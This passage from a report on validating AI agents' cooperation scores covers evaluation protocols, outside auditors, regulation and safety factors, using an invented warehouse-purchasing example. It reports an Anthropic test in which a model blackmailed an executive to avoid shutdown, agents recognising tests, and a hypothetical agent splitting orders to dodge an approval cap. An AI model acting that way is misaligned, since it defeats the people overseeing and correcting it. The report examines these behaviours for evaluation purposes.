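Suppose the true correlation between game choices and helpful behaviour is 0.6, but one game has a reliability of 0.5 and one helpful act has a reliability of only 0.1. The observed correlation would be 0.13. Averaging seven games raises their reliability to 0.88, and averaging 14 acts raises theirs to 0.61, so the observed correlation rises to 0.44. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) applied this approach to real data in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*. They tracked people's helpful acts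 for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The more acts and games they combined, the better the games predicted behaviour.

These results are partly encouraging for tests of AI agents. Noise is easier to reduce with agents than with people, because agents can play a game hundreds of times and a deployed system's log may contain thousands of decisions. Context is harder to account for, because an agent whose cooperation depends on whether its instructions are a paragraph or a list may be at least as sensitive to its situation as a student on campus. The firm should build the warehouse's own features into its simulation and expect the score to apply to little beyond that warehouse.

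Research on people also shows why the outcome has to be chosen before the pilot. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that they linked the games to 46 real-life settings, from tipping to military action. With so many to choose from, researchers can easily think of a reason for a correlation if they find one, or argue that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour if they don't. An evaluator who waits until after the pilot to choose which logged events to use can do the same.

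### Trials with real interacting agents

Trials in which AI agents trade real goods with one another are still rare. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in a one-week marketplace for the company's employees. According to NDTV, 69 people took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should negotiate, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each agent.

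VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth over $4,000, an average of a little more than $21 each. When agents running on different models traded, those on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than those on Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants did not clearly notice the disadvantage of having a weaker agent.

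This market would score as highly cooperative on a metric that counts completed deals, and participants might have described it that way in a survey. The disadvantage appears only in the prices. Anyone testing a forecast about fairness should therefore measure the outcome from transaction records rather than complaints.

Project Deal would also be a good project to compare with a simulation. Before a second marketplace opened, researchers could give simulated agents the same instructions and goods, and record forecasts of the number of deals and the price gap between models. They could then check whether the gap is about as large when the goods are real. Anthropic's earlier Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small business from the company's office, and Beam's vending business are less suitable because they mainly test how an agent deals with customers and suppliers.

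None of these trials started from a cooperation score. GovSim, CoopEval and the Concordia contest produced such scores but did not track the scored agents in real use. A firm that relies on a high score to predict good conduct after deployment is therefore assuming a relationship that these studies did not measure.

Measuring the correlation between simulated scores and later conduct would take many deployed systems, because each system supplies only one pair of numbers. With eight systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, which is higher than the correlation found for even the most realistic dictator game. With 20, it has to exceed about 0.44. Few organisations run 20 different models, but the purchasing firm could reach 20 systems by combining a handful of models with several versions of their instructions. Each combination would control one warehouse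 for a quarter under a cap on orders. The result would apply only to warehouses like these, and systems that share a model would provide less evidence than 20 independent ones.

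## Evaluation by outsiders

An evaluator who works with several companies could collect those 20 systems more easily than any one firm. The better-known advantage of external evaluators, meaning people or organizations independent of the developer, is that they have less reason to want a system to pass. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The purchasing firm's project team did the same when it built the warehouse simulation, ran it 50 times, interpreted the result and recommended dropping human approval.

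Even a careful project team tends to test its agents in the same situations it had in mind when tuning their instructions. It also sees only its own side of any dealings with other companies' agents. A second team that writes its own program is unlikely to repeat the first team's coding errors.

### Four kinds of outside evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment is meant to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. What an outsider can establish depends on how much access the developer gives them.

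| The evaluator | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs the developer's simulation | Code, settings, raw results and the same version of the model | Whether the reported score is reproducible | Whether the simulation resembles real use |
| Runs a new simulation | The agents as the firm will deploy them, but not the developer's code | Whether the result holds in situations the developer didn't choose | How the agents behave when the stakes are real |
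| Audits the validation file | The claim, the pass mark, the test plan and every result, including discarded runs | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Anything missing from the file |
| Inspects deployment records | Logs of orders, messages and stock, and the forecast made beforehand | Whether the score predicted behaviour | Situations that haven't occurred yet |

Re-running a simulation is the least ambitious form of outside evaluation, but it still finds problems. Curvo and colleagues couldn't start GovSim until they had repaired its published files. A successful re-run shows that the developer reported its results correctly, but those results may still reveal nothing about cooperation. If a simulated warehouse holds so much stock that even hoarders can't empty it, the stock will last whether or not the agents cooperate, and a re-run will reproduce that result.

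A new simulation can expose that kind of flaw, and the evaluator doesn't need the developer's code to build one. If the purchasing firm doesn't want to hand over its agents' twenty pages of instructions, it could keep the agents on its own servers and let the evaluator send them messages and receive their orders. The evaluator would have to trust the firm that these are the agents it will deploy, unless someone compares the tested and deployed configurations.

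An auditor can review the file without running a simulation. In May, METR (2026), the organisation that later investigated the ExploitGym agents, reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR was criticising the argument, and the conclusion could still have been true. An auditor of the warehouse file could similarly point out that 50 clean runs don't rule out a shortage rate of 5%, without showing that the agents hoard.

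Only deployment records can show whether a simulated score predicted real conduct. They are also the hardest evidence to get, since they contain customers' data and the firm's prices. Vehicle regulators can supplement such records with their own physical tests, but nobody has an equivalent test for purchasing agents. The best alternative is a supervised pilot whose logs go to both the evaluator and the firm.

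### A protocol for cooperation scores

For a cooperation score, the firm and its evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. They write down the claim, the exact system it covers and the pass mark, and leave a dated copy with someone neither side controls.
2. The firm freezes the system. Nobody changes the model, its instructions or its tools until the tests are over.
3. The evaluators write scenarios and choose co-players that the firm doesn't see.
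4. Two teams build and run the test separately, working from the same written claim but without access to each other's code.
5. The teams compare their results. If these differ by more than chance would explain, each team runs the other's scenarios.
6. They publish both results, any disagreement that remains, and every limit on their access.

The number of held-back scenarios matters more than the number of runs of each. Suppose the agents over-order in one kind of situation out of ten, and the evaluators pick situations at random. With ten scenarios, the chance of missing the problem is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. With 29 scenarios, it falls below 5%. Running a single scenario 29 times would still leave a 90% chance of missing the problem.

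Scenarios may not stay secret for long. If the agents run on a model company's servers, the company receives the text of every scenario and could use it to improve the next version of its model. Unless the contract forbids the company from storing this text, evaluators should treat a scenario as used up after one test. They can then publish it, which helps others repeat the work. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, so that readers can assess an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can replicate it where feasible. It makes an exception for details that people could misuse or that would contaminate later tests, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

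The reason to use two teams is clearest when they disagree. Suppose the firm and the evaluators agree that each team will do 300 runs, and that the agents pass if the 95% upper bound on the shortage rate is below 5%.

| | Shortages | Rate | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2 of 300 | 0.7% | 2.1% | Pass |
| Team B | 11 of 300 | 3.7% | 6.0% | Fail |
| Both teams' runs combined | 13 of 600 | 2.2% | 3.4% | Pass |

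A gap this large between the teams would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so something in their tests probably differs. Combining the runs would hide this and let the agents pass. The teams should instead swap scenarios. If Team A uses Team B's scenarios and finds about as many shortages as Team B did, the scenarios explain the gap, and the firm has to work out which set is more like its warehouse. If Team A still finds very few, the cause is more likely the code or how one of the teams ran the agents.

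Evaluators need permission to report such disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to work with several evaluation organisations and to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's. The evaluators should keep full editorial control, and no payment may depend on what they find.

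*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week assessment at OpenAI by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, that was due to start in early December 2026. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also get selected internal tests of properties such as deception, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

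That last term places little burden on the company and would be worth copying in any contract about cooperation scores. If evaluators report that the company refused to let them add a supplier's agent, for example, readers know that the score doesn't cover that case.

Other terms are stricter. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, may request redactions of non-public information, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models used only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

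### What METR's access to Anthropic gave, and what redaction cost

METR had much deeper access for its study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The study did not examine cooperation among agents, but it shows what outsiders can learn inside a company and how much of that may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, with combined hours equal to about 2.5 full-time jobs, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing budgets, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one.

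In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

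METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but judges it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence gave a factor of less than 2, which is true of 1.97 but would also be true of 1.2, so a reader couldn't tell which was closer to the truth. "Fewer than 5% of runs ended in a shortage" has the same weakness, since it would be true of both 0.1% and 4.9%. An auditor of a cooperation score should ask for the exact number behind every such statement.

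METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The public evidence is mainly an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR estimated that this index has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on a factor of about two, and readers must partly trust its judgement of evidence that nobody else can check. METR says that much of this hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes that judgement harder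 to trust.

METR secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see which conclusions rest on undisclosed evidence, but they can't judge how strong that evidence is.

Evaluators of cooperation scores should be able to get better terms. A competitor would gain little from knowing the pass mark or the number of simulated quarters in which a warehouse ran out of chips. The firm has more reason to protect its agents' instructions, its prices and its suppliers' names. Before the tests, it could agree that it may redact those details but not the counts, the scenarios already used or the disagreements between the teams.

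### When the agents belong to different firms

Even a firm that gives its evaluator everything it has can't supply another company's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. The Australian government funded the report, which is the sequel to the Gradient Institute's guide for organisations that control all the agents involved. The report distinguishes three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The examples and the last column in the table apply these tiers to the purchasing firm.

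| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Who could test the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Six agents share the firm's own warehouse | The firm |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under agreed rules | Agents from several manufacturers order through a supplier's platform | The platform's operator, or an evaluator with access to all the agents |
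| Open environments | No central authority | Agents deal with unknown sellers on the internet | Nobody completely |

At the federated tier, organisations can no longer control the whole system alone, and mismatched incentives cause new failures. Some failures arise from interactions between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

A hypothetical example shows how two careful tests can miss such a failure. Two manufacturers each order 600 chips a week from one supplier, which can deliver 1,400. Both firms use agents that try to stay ahead in the queue by ordering 10% more than the other firm did the week before. Each firm tests its agents against a scripted rival that always orders 600. Its agents order 660, so the total stays at 1,260 and the supplier never runs short.

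In real use, both firms order 660 in the first week after the agents take over, or 1,320 in total. In the second week, each orders 726, and the total of 1,452 is more than the supplier can deliver. Both tests were accurate, but neither included an agent that reacted in the same way, so more runs wouldn't have helped. Neither firm can inspect or change the other's agents, which may be working as their owner intended.

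An outside evaluator could connect both firms' agents to one simulated supplier without showing either firm the other's instructions. This may be the strongest reason to use outsiders to evaluate cooperation in particular, since a second internal team could in principle replicate a firm's own results but wouldn't have access to a competitor's agents. The evaluator would need the owners' consent and would have to keep the firms from using the tests to exchange plans about orders or prices, which could become a form of collusion.

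Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The exercise examined the risks from agents that each company used internally, so it is a precedent for giving one outside organisation access to several companies' models at once, but not for testing how different companies' agents interact.

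Open environments are even harder to evaluate because the population of agents changes and nobody has a list of its members. Reid and colleagues include methods for evaluating multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. An evaluator can test a system with a sample of likely counterparties, but a good score supports claims only about how the system behaves with similar agents.

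### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders without special access can still base one kind of forecast on real use. Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model. They tried the same method with WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Reflection AI also used. The public conversations gave weaker forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT than OpenAI's private ones did, but the forecasts were still informative.

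Outsiders can repeat this with a released model using only an ordinary paid account. They can also put the same conversations to models from several companies, which they can't do with any developer's private records. To test a model before its release, they still need the developer to give them access.

Checking the forecast is harder because only the developer can count how often the misbehaviour occurs in its own service, so outsiders depend on it to publish the real rates. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers share both forecasts and outcomes in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. If OpenAI published the rate of each kind of misbehaviour after every release, anyone with the public conversations could test their own forecasts against those rates.

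Outsiders mostly cannot check cooperation scores this way at present. WildChat contains conversations between people and chatbots, with no agents sharing a warehouse. OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT left out enterprise customers and companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, where many business agents would probably be found. A group of manufacturers could create a comparable resource by removing names and prices from their agents' logs and publishing the rest, including the stock and pending deliveries at each decision. Outsiders could then start simulations from real situations and let all the agents continue from there.

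### What the rules require

The European Union has gone furthest towards expecting outside evaluation of AI models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice gives makers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign commit to a full assessment of systemic risks, at least before they put a model on the market.

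Appendix 3 requires the tests in that assessment to be internally and externally valid and reproducible, and it requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff. A company doesn't need the independent evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The lighter tests that companies run throughout a model's life, such as automated ones, need not meet the appendix's requirements.

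The chapter covers interacting agents only briefly. Its list of tendencies that can make a model risky includes collusion and conflict with other AI systems, so a signatory has a reason to look for them. But the commitments apply to models, not to the systems others build from them, although assessments should consider software into which a model will foreseeably be integrated. The chapter prescribes no test in which agents from different companies interact. The purchasing firm has no duties under the chapter because it only uses a model.

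Illinois's SB 315 is the first U.S. state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the audits start in 2028. They could give outsiders regular access to a developer's safety records. But auditing a developer is different from testing how its customers' agents behave towards one another, so a clean audit would not validate a cooperation score.

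Federal guidance is voluntary and more technical. AI 800-2, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published as a draft in January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It is useful for the steps a cooperation test shares with other benchmarks, such as defining the objective, running the test consistently and reporting uncertainty. It does not provide a method for validating a simulated group of agents against real use.

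A separate document outlines a broader standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. NIST proposes to write only a "zero draft", a starting text that standards bodies would then develop. It doesn't expect the draft to prescribe methods, because these are changing so quickly. An evaluator could cite such a standard as a reason to define the purpose of a test, but would still have to choose and defend the metric, scenarios and pass mark.

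### Who can do the work, and who pays for it

The exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator reflects a shortage of such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise in how evaluations of frontier models go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The criteria for a qualified evaluator are still under discussion, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on them.

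The shortage is less of an obstacle for cooperation scores than for studies like METR's. Curvo and colleagues reproduced the main GovSim results with about 70 hours of computing time and no access to any company's secrets. The 600 runs by two teams would cost $3,000 in model fees at GovSim's old price of about five dollars a run, and the evaluators' time would cost far more. Dropping human approval saves the purchasing firm at most $60,000 a year, so the full protocol may cost more than it saves for a single warehouse. It makes more sense for a supplier of purchasing agents with hundreds of customers, or for several manufacturers that share the cost. A firm on its own could start with an audit of its file. UK AISI reports that its French counterpart similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision their work is meant to inform.

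The most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence is payment by the firm it evaluates, and some evaluators refuse it. Donations fund METR, although AI companies have given it free model access and tokens, the units they use to bill for model use. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

An evaluator who refuses a fee may still have other ties to the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets conditions for independent evaluators' work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't prevent companies from using future access as leverage, since an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures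 and cooling-off periods, which might address some of the concern about job offers. The access problem is harder to solve because it affects honest evaluators as much as corrupt ones, and disclosure doesn't remove it.

Several proposals would take control of funding or the choice of evaluator away from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide accreditation and funding, on the ground that safety claims now rest on the companies' own tests or on assessors they picked. With only a common fund, each company could still decide which evaluators to give access. A clearinghouse that also assigned evaluators would do more, provided that companies couldn't reject the ones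 they disliked.

Standards for evaluations are still immature. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and about evaluators' independence. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption and sets out to build shared approaches. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Replication and held-back scenarios are useful without an official standard, so waiting for one would be a mistake. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

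This could happen with cooperation scores even if every evaluator were competent and independent. Two outside teams could compute the System Health index correctly and still give 64 points to groups that used up their resource in the first month. Evaluators therefore need the right to reject the metric before they agree to a pass mark.

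## Turning a validated score into a decision

Once evaluators have accepted a metric and a pass mark, the purchasing firm still has to decide what the agents may do. It can base that decision on a short validation file, so that a manager or auditor who took no part in the work can see what supports the decision.

### The completed file for the purchasing agents

All the figures in this file are invented. The firm has lowered the stoppage risk it will accept from 5% to 2% a quarter, because at 5% it would only break even. At 2%, stoppages would cost $6,000 a quarter on average, so dropping the buyer's approval would still save $9,000.

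| Part of the file | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | With their present model, instructions and tools, and without human approval, the six agents have a less than 2% chance of stopping a factory by over-ordering in a quarter of normal demand. |
| Measure | The share of simulated quarters in which the warehouse can't fill an order. Two scripted hoarders empty it in week eight, so the test can fail. A second measure counts the weeks in which an agent orders less than its factory needs. |
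| Robustness | There was no shortage in 1,500 varied runs, which puts the rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence. The agents order 6% more when their instructions are a list, so the firm has locked the text. |
| Differences from deployment | The simulation has every tool the agents will use. It has no supplier's agents, so the claim doesn't cover them. The agents may have recognised the test. |
| Field comparison | The firm forecast that 2% of orders in a one-quarter pilot would exceed 110 chips. The log shows 4 of 78, or 5.1%. |
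| Outside review | A second team found no shortage in 300 runs of 30 scenarios the firm hadn't seen. It objected that the firm had no evidence for its safety factor. |
| Decision | Each agent may order up to 110 chips a week without approval. A buyer decides on anything above that. The permission expires after one quarter. |

The second measure is there because agents that do nothing can pass a badly designed test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which such agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Six purchasing agents that never ordered anything would have a perfect record on shortages, even though every factory would be idle.

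Both measures need only arithmetic. If the firm also wanted to report broken promises, it would have to show that different raters find the same ones. For scores that decide whether a system is deployed, Caban proposes a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80, where 1 means raters agree perfectly and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Percentage agreement can be misleading when few promises are flagged as broken. Suppose two raters each flag three of 100 promises, but only one promise is on both lists. They agree on 96% of the promises, yet alpha is only 0.32. Caban also warns that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted simulation, so a high alpha doesn't show that the simulated warehouse is realistic.

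The cap in the last row works even if the simulation is wrong, because the warehouse's reserve can cover orders of that size for a quarter. The reserve could be down to 80 chips by the end of that quarter, so the firm has to check the stock before renewing the permission.

### Safety factors

The simulated shortage rate was a tenth of the limit, but the firm didn't approve unlimited ordering because it doesn't know how far the real rate could be from the simulated one. To allow for this uncertainty, the firm multiplies the simulated rate by a safety factor, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

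With a simulated rate of 0.2% and a limit of 2%, the firm has to argue that its simulation doesn't understate the risk by more than a factor of 10. If the simulation understates it by a factor of 5, the actual rate is 1%, which is within the limit, but a factor of 21 puts the rate at 4.2%, which exceeds it.

The factors 5 and 21 come from OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT. Most of those forecasts were within a factor of 5 of the real rate, and the worst was off by a factor of 21. These factors are a poor fit for a warehouse because the forecasts concerned single replies to people, whereas a shortage results from weeks of interaction among agents. Williams and colleagues also counted errors in both directions, but a safety factor has to cover only underestimates. Even for chat, they write that errors as large as the worst one limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

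The firm's own pilot is a better source. Large orders were 2.6 times as common in the pilot as forecast, and because it had only 78 orders, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.4%, or 5.7 times the forecast. These factors measure the error in predicting single orders, and the risk of a shortage can grow much faster than the rate of large orders. The agents therefore may not pass, even though both factors are below 10.

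Suppose each of the six agents independently has a 1.17% chance of hoarding, which means ordering 150 chips a week for the whole quarter. It takes two hoarders to empty the warehouse in 13 weeks. The chance that at least two agents hoard is 0.2%, the same as the simulated limit in the file. The table shows what happens if the simulation understates hoarding as much as it understated large orders.

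| Understatement for each agent | Chance that one agent hoards | Chance of a shortage | Safety factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 2.6 times | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.4 |
| 5.7 times | 6.7% | 5.6% | 28 |

The risk rises roughly with the square of the error, because two agents have to go wrong together. If the agents copied one another, the risk could rise differently. A factor measured on one quantity therefore can't simply be applied to another, and the choice of factor needs evidence. The file should record where the factor comes from, which outcome it was measured on and how uncertain it is.

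Multiplying by a factor cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If the firm had tested agents that never order, 1,500 clean runs would again have given an upper bound of 0.2%. A factor of 5 would have raised that bound to 1%, and the agents would have passed.

### What a pass is worth

A customer who buys a purchasing system that passed a simulated test wants to know how likely it is to behave badly anyway. That depends on how many of the systems tested were bad to begin with. In a hypothetical group of 200 systems, 20 behave badly in use. The test correctly flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

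| | Behave badly in use | Behave well in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Passed | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Four of the 148 systems that pass are bad, so a pass lowers the customer's risk from 10% to 2.7%. Of the 52 flagged systems, 16 (31%) are bad, so most flagged systems would have behaved well.

Passing the same test is less reassuring when more of the systems on the market are bad. If 80 of the 200 systems were bad, 16 of the 112 that passed would be too, or 14%. A pass is also less reassuring if bad systems can recognise a test and behave well during it. If the simulation caught only 40% of the original 20 bad systems, 12 of the 156 that passed would be bad. That is 7.7%, not much better than the 10% the customer would face without a test.

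Whether 2.7% is low enough depends on the stakes. In the rule that Kaur derives, $L$ is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. An evaluator should release a system only if

$$L \times \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} \le 1.$$

If a system passes, the odds that it is bad are 4 to 144, or 1 to 36. Someone who thinks releasing a bad system is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay should accept the pass, while someone who puts the ratio at 100 should ask for more evidence, which can take many runs. Starting from even odds, the second person would need 915 clean runs to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

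Nobody knows the 80% and the 20% for any cooperation score, because calculating them requires data on how scored systems behaved in use. Some of those data are never collected when a test decides which systems get used. If the market admits only the 148 systems that passed, people will eventually notice the four bad ones, but they will never learn how many of the 52 flagged systems would have behaved badly. They therefore can't work out what share of bad systems the test catches. To find out, evaluators need to try out some flagged systems too, under caps that keep any damage small. They also need data on many systems, because a test that caught 16 of 20 bad ones might have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

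### Simulated failures, simulated successes and false alarms

A failure in a simulation can justify adding a precaution more easily than a success can justify removing one. If agents empty the warehouse after a false report of late deliveries, and do so again when another team repeats the test, we know they are capable of hoarding. If they pass every test, they may still hoard in a situation the tests didn't cover.

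This asymmetry concerns what is possible, but a clean record can be the stronger evidence about how often something happens. Kaur uses a test of 520 prompts to compare the hypotheses that a model fails 1% of the time and that it fails 0.5% of the time. A clean record favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while a single failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. One failure in 520 runs should therefore worry the firm more if it can tolerate only very rare failures.

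Failures in staged tests also need careful interpretation. In an Anthropic test, a model read fictional emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends treating such results as early warnings. The tests aren't ordinary interactions and don't prove that deployed models have malicious goals, but researchers can't fully explain the behaviour or reliably prevent it. A failure can also be an artefact of the game, as GPT-4o-mini's collapse in the fishing version of GovSim may have been.

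Precautions cost money, so false alarms can make a test worse than no test. Suppose each of the 200 invented systems controls one warehouse, human approval costs $15,000 a quarter, a stoppage costs $300,000, and only bad systems cause stoppages. The table shows the total quarterly cost of three policies.

| Policy (all figures invented) | Bad systems have a 30% chance of causing a stoppage | Bad systems have a 10% chance |
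|---|---|---|
| Drop approval for all 200 | $1.80 million | $0.60 million |
| Drop it for the 148 that pass | $1.14 million | $0.90 million |
| Keep it for all 200 | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |

The test saves money if a bad system has more than about a 16% chance of causing a stoppage. At 10%, using the test costs $300,000 more than trusting every system, because the firms pay for approval at 36 warehouses that don't need it. Small firms may suffer most from false alarms, since they have less money to contest a result or wait for another test.

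Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments as the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can expose people to serious harm. Precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse reduce both risks. A simulated failure is a good reason to keep a cap for another quarter and run a pilot, but a weak reason to ban a product permanently.

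### Matching the decision to the evidence

The firm has options between unlimited trust and a ban. The table lists five decisions, ordered by how much evidence they need, with example wording. Its figures are invented.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Justified wording | Unjustified wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to test next | A few runs of a verified simulation | "Two groups emptied the warehouse after a false delivery notice. We will test this further." | "AI agents panic when deliveries are late." |
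| Require a pilot | A repeatable failure, or a good score that nobody has compared with real use | "No shortage occurred in 1,500 simulated quarters. We don't know how well this predicts real orders." | "Testing has shown that the agents are safe." |
| Set limits on use | A plausible route to harm, and a limit that works even if the score is wrong | "Each agent may order up to 110 chips a week without approval until the end of the quarter." | "The agents are cooperative, so we need no other safeguards." |
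| Approve release | A strict robustness audit, accurate forecasts in a pilot with all six agents, and outside review | "In this warehouse and configuration, we estimate the risk of a stoppage at less than 2% a quarter." | "The agents will cooperate wherever we use them." |
| Certify ethical conduct | Evidence about everyone the agents affect, in many real situations, including ones where misconduct would pay | "The agents kept 97 of the 100 promises they made in the pilot." | "These agents behave ethically." |

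The third decision can require less trust in the simulation than the second might suggest, because a well-chosen cap limits the damage whether or not the agents are restrained. The firm still needs to check that the cap covers the right purchases. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company has one agent that keeps goods in stock and another that saves cash. The cash-saving agent requires approval for large orders, so the stocking agent splits its purchases into $9,999 orders, just below the threshold. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. The chip cap therefore has to apply to each agent's weekly total, not to single orders.

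The firm's file doesn't contain enough evidence for the fourth decision. Its only forecast about real orders was too low by a factor of 2.6, and the firm has no good estimate of how such an error affects the risk of a shortage. Another quarter under the cap would give it more data. If it recorded what the agents tried to order, it could also see how often two of them over-ordered at the same time, which its safety factor depends on.

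The justified wording in the last row reports one kind of conduct in one place, so it is not a certificate. No cooperation score currently supports a general certificate of ethical behaviour, and neither do broader tests of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluations for signs of misalignment as still nascent. These evaluations have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, which is much harder scientifically than finding out what it can do.

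### When approval lapses

An approval covers the system that the evaluators tested. The firm should list in advance which changes end it and which tests it will then repeat:

- **A new model.** The firm repeats the robustness audit and the pilot, even if the supplier calls the new version a minor update. If it rents the model, its contract should require notice of updates.
- **New instructions.** The firm repeats the runs that were most sensitive to wording. The list format that made GPT-5.2 stop cooperating would have looked like a harmless edit.
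- **A new tool.** The firm checks what new harm the tool makes possible, then tests the agents with it in a copy of the ordering system.
- **New co-players.** The firm runs mixed groups that include the newcomer, because the old agents may change their behaviour although nobody has changed them.

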